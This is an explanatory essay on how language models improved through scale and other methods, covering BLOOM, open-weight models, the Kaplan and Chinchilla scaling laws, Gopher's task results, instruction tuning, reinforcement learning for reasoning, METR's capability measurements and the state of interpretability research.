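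BigScience tried to show that a newcomer without much money could also build a large language model. About a thousand volunteer researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022. It has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and its training text covers 46 human languages. The volunteers documented where that text came from, much as Bender and Gebru had asked. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) writes that BLOOM cost single-digit millions of dollars but was not among the best models, because smaller ones trained for longer could beat it. BLOOM matched GPT-3's size two years later, when size was already a poor guide to quality. By the time GPT-4 appeared, BLOOM's budget would no longer have covered the leading model's final training run.

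Companies have since done more than volunteers to open up access, by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, found that the best of these were about four months behind the leading models on a combined index of abilities. On cybersecurity tasks the lag was six to seven months in October. Many users do not want the largest version of a model. When Lohn looked at downloads of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023, the version with 7 billion parameters had been downloaded 25 times as often as the one with 65 billion, probably because it fits on a single chip.

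Price matters more to businesses now that they run models all day. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies were shifting towards cheaper open models, and Uber said it had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Amazon sells computing power for running such models, so Vogels had reason to welcome the shift.

Many of these models are Chinese, which has turned a question about corporate power into one about national security. The chairmen of two US House committees began an investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes their concern about Chinese models in products that handle sensitive data. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)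 argues for American open models by comparing them to open-source software. Amazon released an open model, Ergo, on 1 December.

A business, a university or a small country can therefore run a model only months behind the best on its own machines, and no supplier can switch it off. But training a rival to the best models is as far out of their reach as ever. Downloaded models rarely come with what is needed to reproduce them, and developers released open-source training code for only 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The companies that give weights away are large, or at least well funded. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 led the open models on cybersecurity, spent $216 million on research computing in a single year before it went public.

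Some of them also use the leading companies' models to train their own. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Denain and Wu consider this one possible reason why MiniMax could use a larger share of its computing for final training runs than OpenAI did, but they are tentative because they have only three companies to compare. If they are right, open models are cheap partly because other companies have already paid for some of the development.

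## Whether greater size was enough

The laboratories that paid for larger models in 2021 had a formula for what the extra size should bring. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained models with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's error, meaning its average penalty per token on text held back from training. As long as text and training time were plentiful, the error L depended on the number of parameters N in a very regular way:

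L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Doubling a model's parameters multiplies its error by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, which should cut the error by only about 8%, from 1.60 to 1.47. It would typically assign the right next token a probability of 23%, compared with 20% for GPT-3.

This assumes that the larger model gets enough text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that tripling a model's size requires about 2.3 times as much text, but Microsoft and Nvidia used slightly less than OpenAI had. Still, the same research encouraged laboratories to put size first, implying that with ten times the computation they should make a model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems odd, because in Kaplan's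 formulas error falls slightly faster with more text than with more parameters. Kaplan's team preferred size because larger models learned more from each token, so training a very large model and stopping early reached a given error with the least computation.

### Gopher's uneven gains

A model's error in predicting raw text is a poor guide to what it can do, so DeepMind looked at how size affected performance on particular tasks. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion for the largest, Gopher. All six trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, so any difference between them comes from size and the computation that goes with it. The researchers tested the models on 152 tasks, 124 of which had published results from other language models. Gopher beat the best published result on 100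 of those 124.

Compared with the smaller models in its family, Gopher improved by more than 25% on 79 tasks, by less on 57, and not at all on 16. The gains were largest in subjects such as medicine, science and the humanities, and much smaller in logic, common sense and mathematics. On abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

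Reading comprehension shows how suddenly an ability can appear. On a multiple-choice exam for high-school pupils, where guessing would score about 25%, the model with 7.1 billion parameters got 31% and Gopher got 72%. DeepMind could not have predicted where this rise would occur from Kaplan's smooth curve, although it may look sudden only because the team trained no model between those two sizes. Factors other than size also mattered. Megatron-Turing NLG, nearly twice as large as Gopher, scored 48% on the same exam, though with a different style of prompt. A system built from a 223-million-parameter model and trained specifically for such exams scored over 90%.

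In fact-checking, larger Gopher models were better at separating true claims from false ones, but not at separating false claims from those the evidence left open. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply, which is close to what Heaven had written about GPT-3.

### Chinchilla and the shortage of training text

Three months after Heaven's article, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), by another DeepMind team, showed that Gopher was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the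 best balance between model size and amount of text.

They estimated it in three ways. First they trained models of many sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest error at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine budgets and varied the size within each. The error fell and then rose again as models grew, so every budget had a best size. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

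L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the error that no model can avoid, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to limited training text. All three methods led to the advice to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan to how the models were trained. Engineers normally make smaller and smaller corrections to the parameters towards the end of a run, which helps the model settle. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so measurements taken partway through a run, before the corrections had shrunk, made the error look too high. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small.

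To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. On 57 academic and professional exams, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, though it did worse on college mathematics and formal logic. A panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also scored 82% on the high-school reading exam, and it did worse than Gopher on just four of 62 tasks in another collection. The comparison involves only one pair of large models, and the team had also switched to a somewhat better training algorithm, but the gains are too broad for the algorithm to be a likely explanation.

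The fitted formula turned out to contain a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its researchers confirmed, and rounding had made the published numbers worse. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which had used 20. The new fit is

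L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366,

and it puts the best ratio at about 20, in agreement with the first two methods. So the correction made the case for Chinchilla stronger. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to Chinchilla and three earlier models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Error due to limited size | Error due to limited text |
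|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

The models were trained on different text, so these figures are estimates based on their sizes, not measurements. At the best split between parameters and text, the last two columns should be nearly equal, as they are for Chinchilla. For the other models, the shortage of text adds at least twice as much error as the shortage of parameters. Tripling GPT-3 to the size of Megatron-Turing NLG lowers the total error by less than 1%, whereas Kaplan's formula predicted 8%. Even a model of infinite size would have an avoidable error of 0.132 if it were trained on only 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's is 0.157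 with 70 billion parameters.

A smaller model also costs less to run each time somebody uses it, so developers have often trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Human feedback and reasoning

Chinchilla was still a text predictor, and people who type a request usually want something other than a likely continuation of it. A model trained only on web text may respond to an instruction with more instructions, because instructions often appear in lists on the web.

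OpenAI dealt with this by further training, which it described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings a second network learned to give each answer a score r, such that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

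In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

Human evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the kind of requests OpenAI's customers sent, training on what people wanted improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. The test does not show that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one. When both models had 175 billion parameters, evaluators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a few examples in its prompt. Since a better prompt made up some of the difference, GPT-3 must already have had part of the ability.

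Developers later used reinforcement learning to improve models' problem-solving as well as their behavior. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of working before it answers. To train such a model, developers have it attempt a problem many times, check the final answers with a program, and make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. People don't have to rank the answers, but the method works best where a program can tell right from wrong. It also gives developers another way to use more computation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working uses about a hundred times as much computation as one with the same parameters that writes 100.

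In its work on the model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran an unusually clean test of whether a language model could improve without getting larger. It took a finished model, added no parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from about 16% to over 70%. The size of the starting model probably still mattered, since a smaller model from another company, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 47% when DeepSeek gave it similar training.

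Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds progress speeding up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It finds no speedup on a fourth measure, which reinforcement learning has not targeted, although there are few earlier results for comparison.

### What the models of 2026 can do

Readers of Heaven's 2021 article could compare models by parameter count. When Heaven (2026) wrote *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what's a parameter?*, he did not know the counts for many leading models. He reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 is believed to have at least a trillion parameters and possibly as many as seven trillion. A dense model of that size would have been wasteful in 2021. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a trillion parameters made sense only with more than 200 times the compute used to train Gopher, a level Grok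 4 passed in 2025.

Mathematics, where Gopher gained little from its size, has since become one of AI's strongest subjects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the year's results. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Rae and colleagues were right that scale alone was unlikely to achieve this, but anyone who took their finding as a limit on language models was badly wrong.

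The length of software tasks that models can finish has also grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR then added tasks that take people far longer. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, still found some abilities improving exponentially and reported that they were getting harder to measure.

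METR's results are weaker on tasks that a program can't mark. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models can also still fail at very simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also started from questions that at least one model had failed, so everyday failure rates should be lower. Misreading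 images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

### Scale or new methods

Kaplan's remark that "we got there just by scale" holds up fairly well if scale includes text and computation. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but was trained on nearly five times as much text. Training Grok 4 took vastly more computation than training GPT-3, and reinforcement learning also uses computation to improve a model's abilities. A prediction in 2021 that more computation would produce better models, whether or not it went into parameters, would have held up very well.

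But developers still had to choose how to use the computation. InstructGPT and DeepSeek's experiment both produced large gains at a fixed model size, in different abilities depending on what the developers rewarded, which is hard to explain if only the amount of computation matters. Most plausibly, training on huge amounts of text gives a model broad knowledge and partial skills, and the later methods make some of those skills reliable. A laboratory that had kept its 2021 methods and only added parameters would have run into the shortage of text almost at once.

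The causes of progress are also getting harder to separate, because AI now does some of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises a study by METR. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

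Nobody has a settled explanation of why scale works. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) states that the reason error follows a power law "remains unclear". One proposal, from the physicist Eric Michaud and colleagues, is that text contains many separate patterns and that models learn the most common ones first. Suppose the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the first n patterns still gets the rest wrong, and the total frequency of those remaining patterns is proportional to n^−α. If n grows in step with the number of parameters, the error falls as a power law with a small exponent, as Kaplan observed. This would also explain why returns diminish, since each further pattern is rarer than the last. The proposal does not identify the patterns in a real model, or predict when they will combine into an ability that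 people care about.

Research into the models' inner workings has not filled this gap. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can help safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating some of its internal activity into text looks more tractable. Google DeepMind's team had already reported turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams can still learn useful things about a model, but neither can fully explain how it does what it does, which Heaven had called unclear in 2020.

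### Heaven's later view

Heaven's position seems to have changed less than the technology has. In December 2025 he wrote the opening essay for MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, a set of articles on whether AI was living up to its promises. Heaven (2025) describes the year as one of reckoning and asks, "When the wow factor is gone, what's left?" His question is about the technology as a whole, whereas in 2021 he had doubted that another giant model would teach researchers much, but he shows the same distrust of the companies' promises.

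The question was a fair one about products that had disappointed their buyers, but it soon became outdated as a description of the research, because the mathematical results that Kelly and colleagues list came within the following year.
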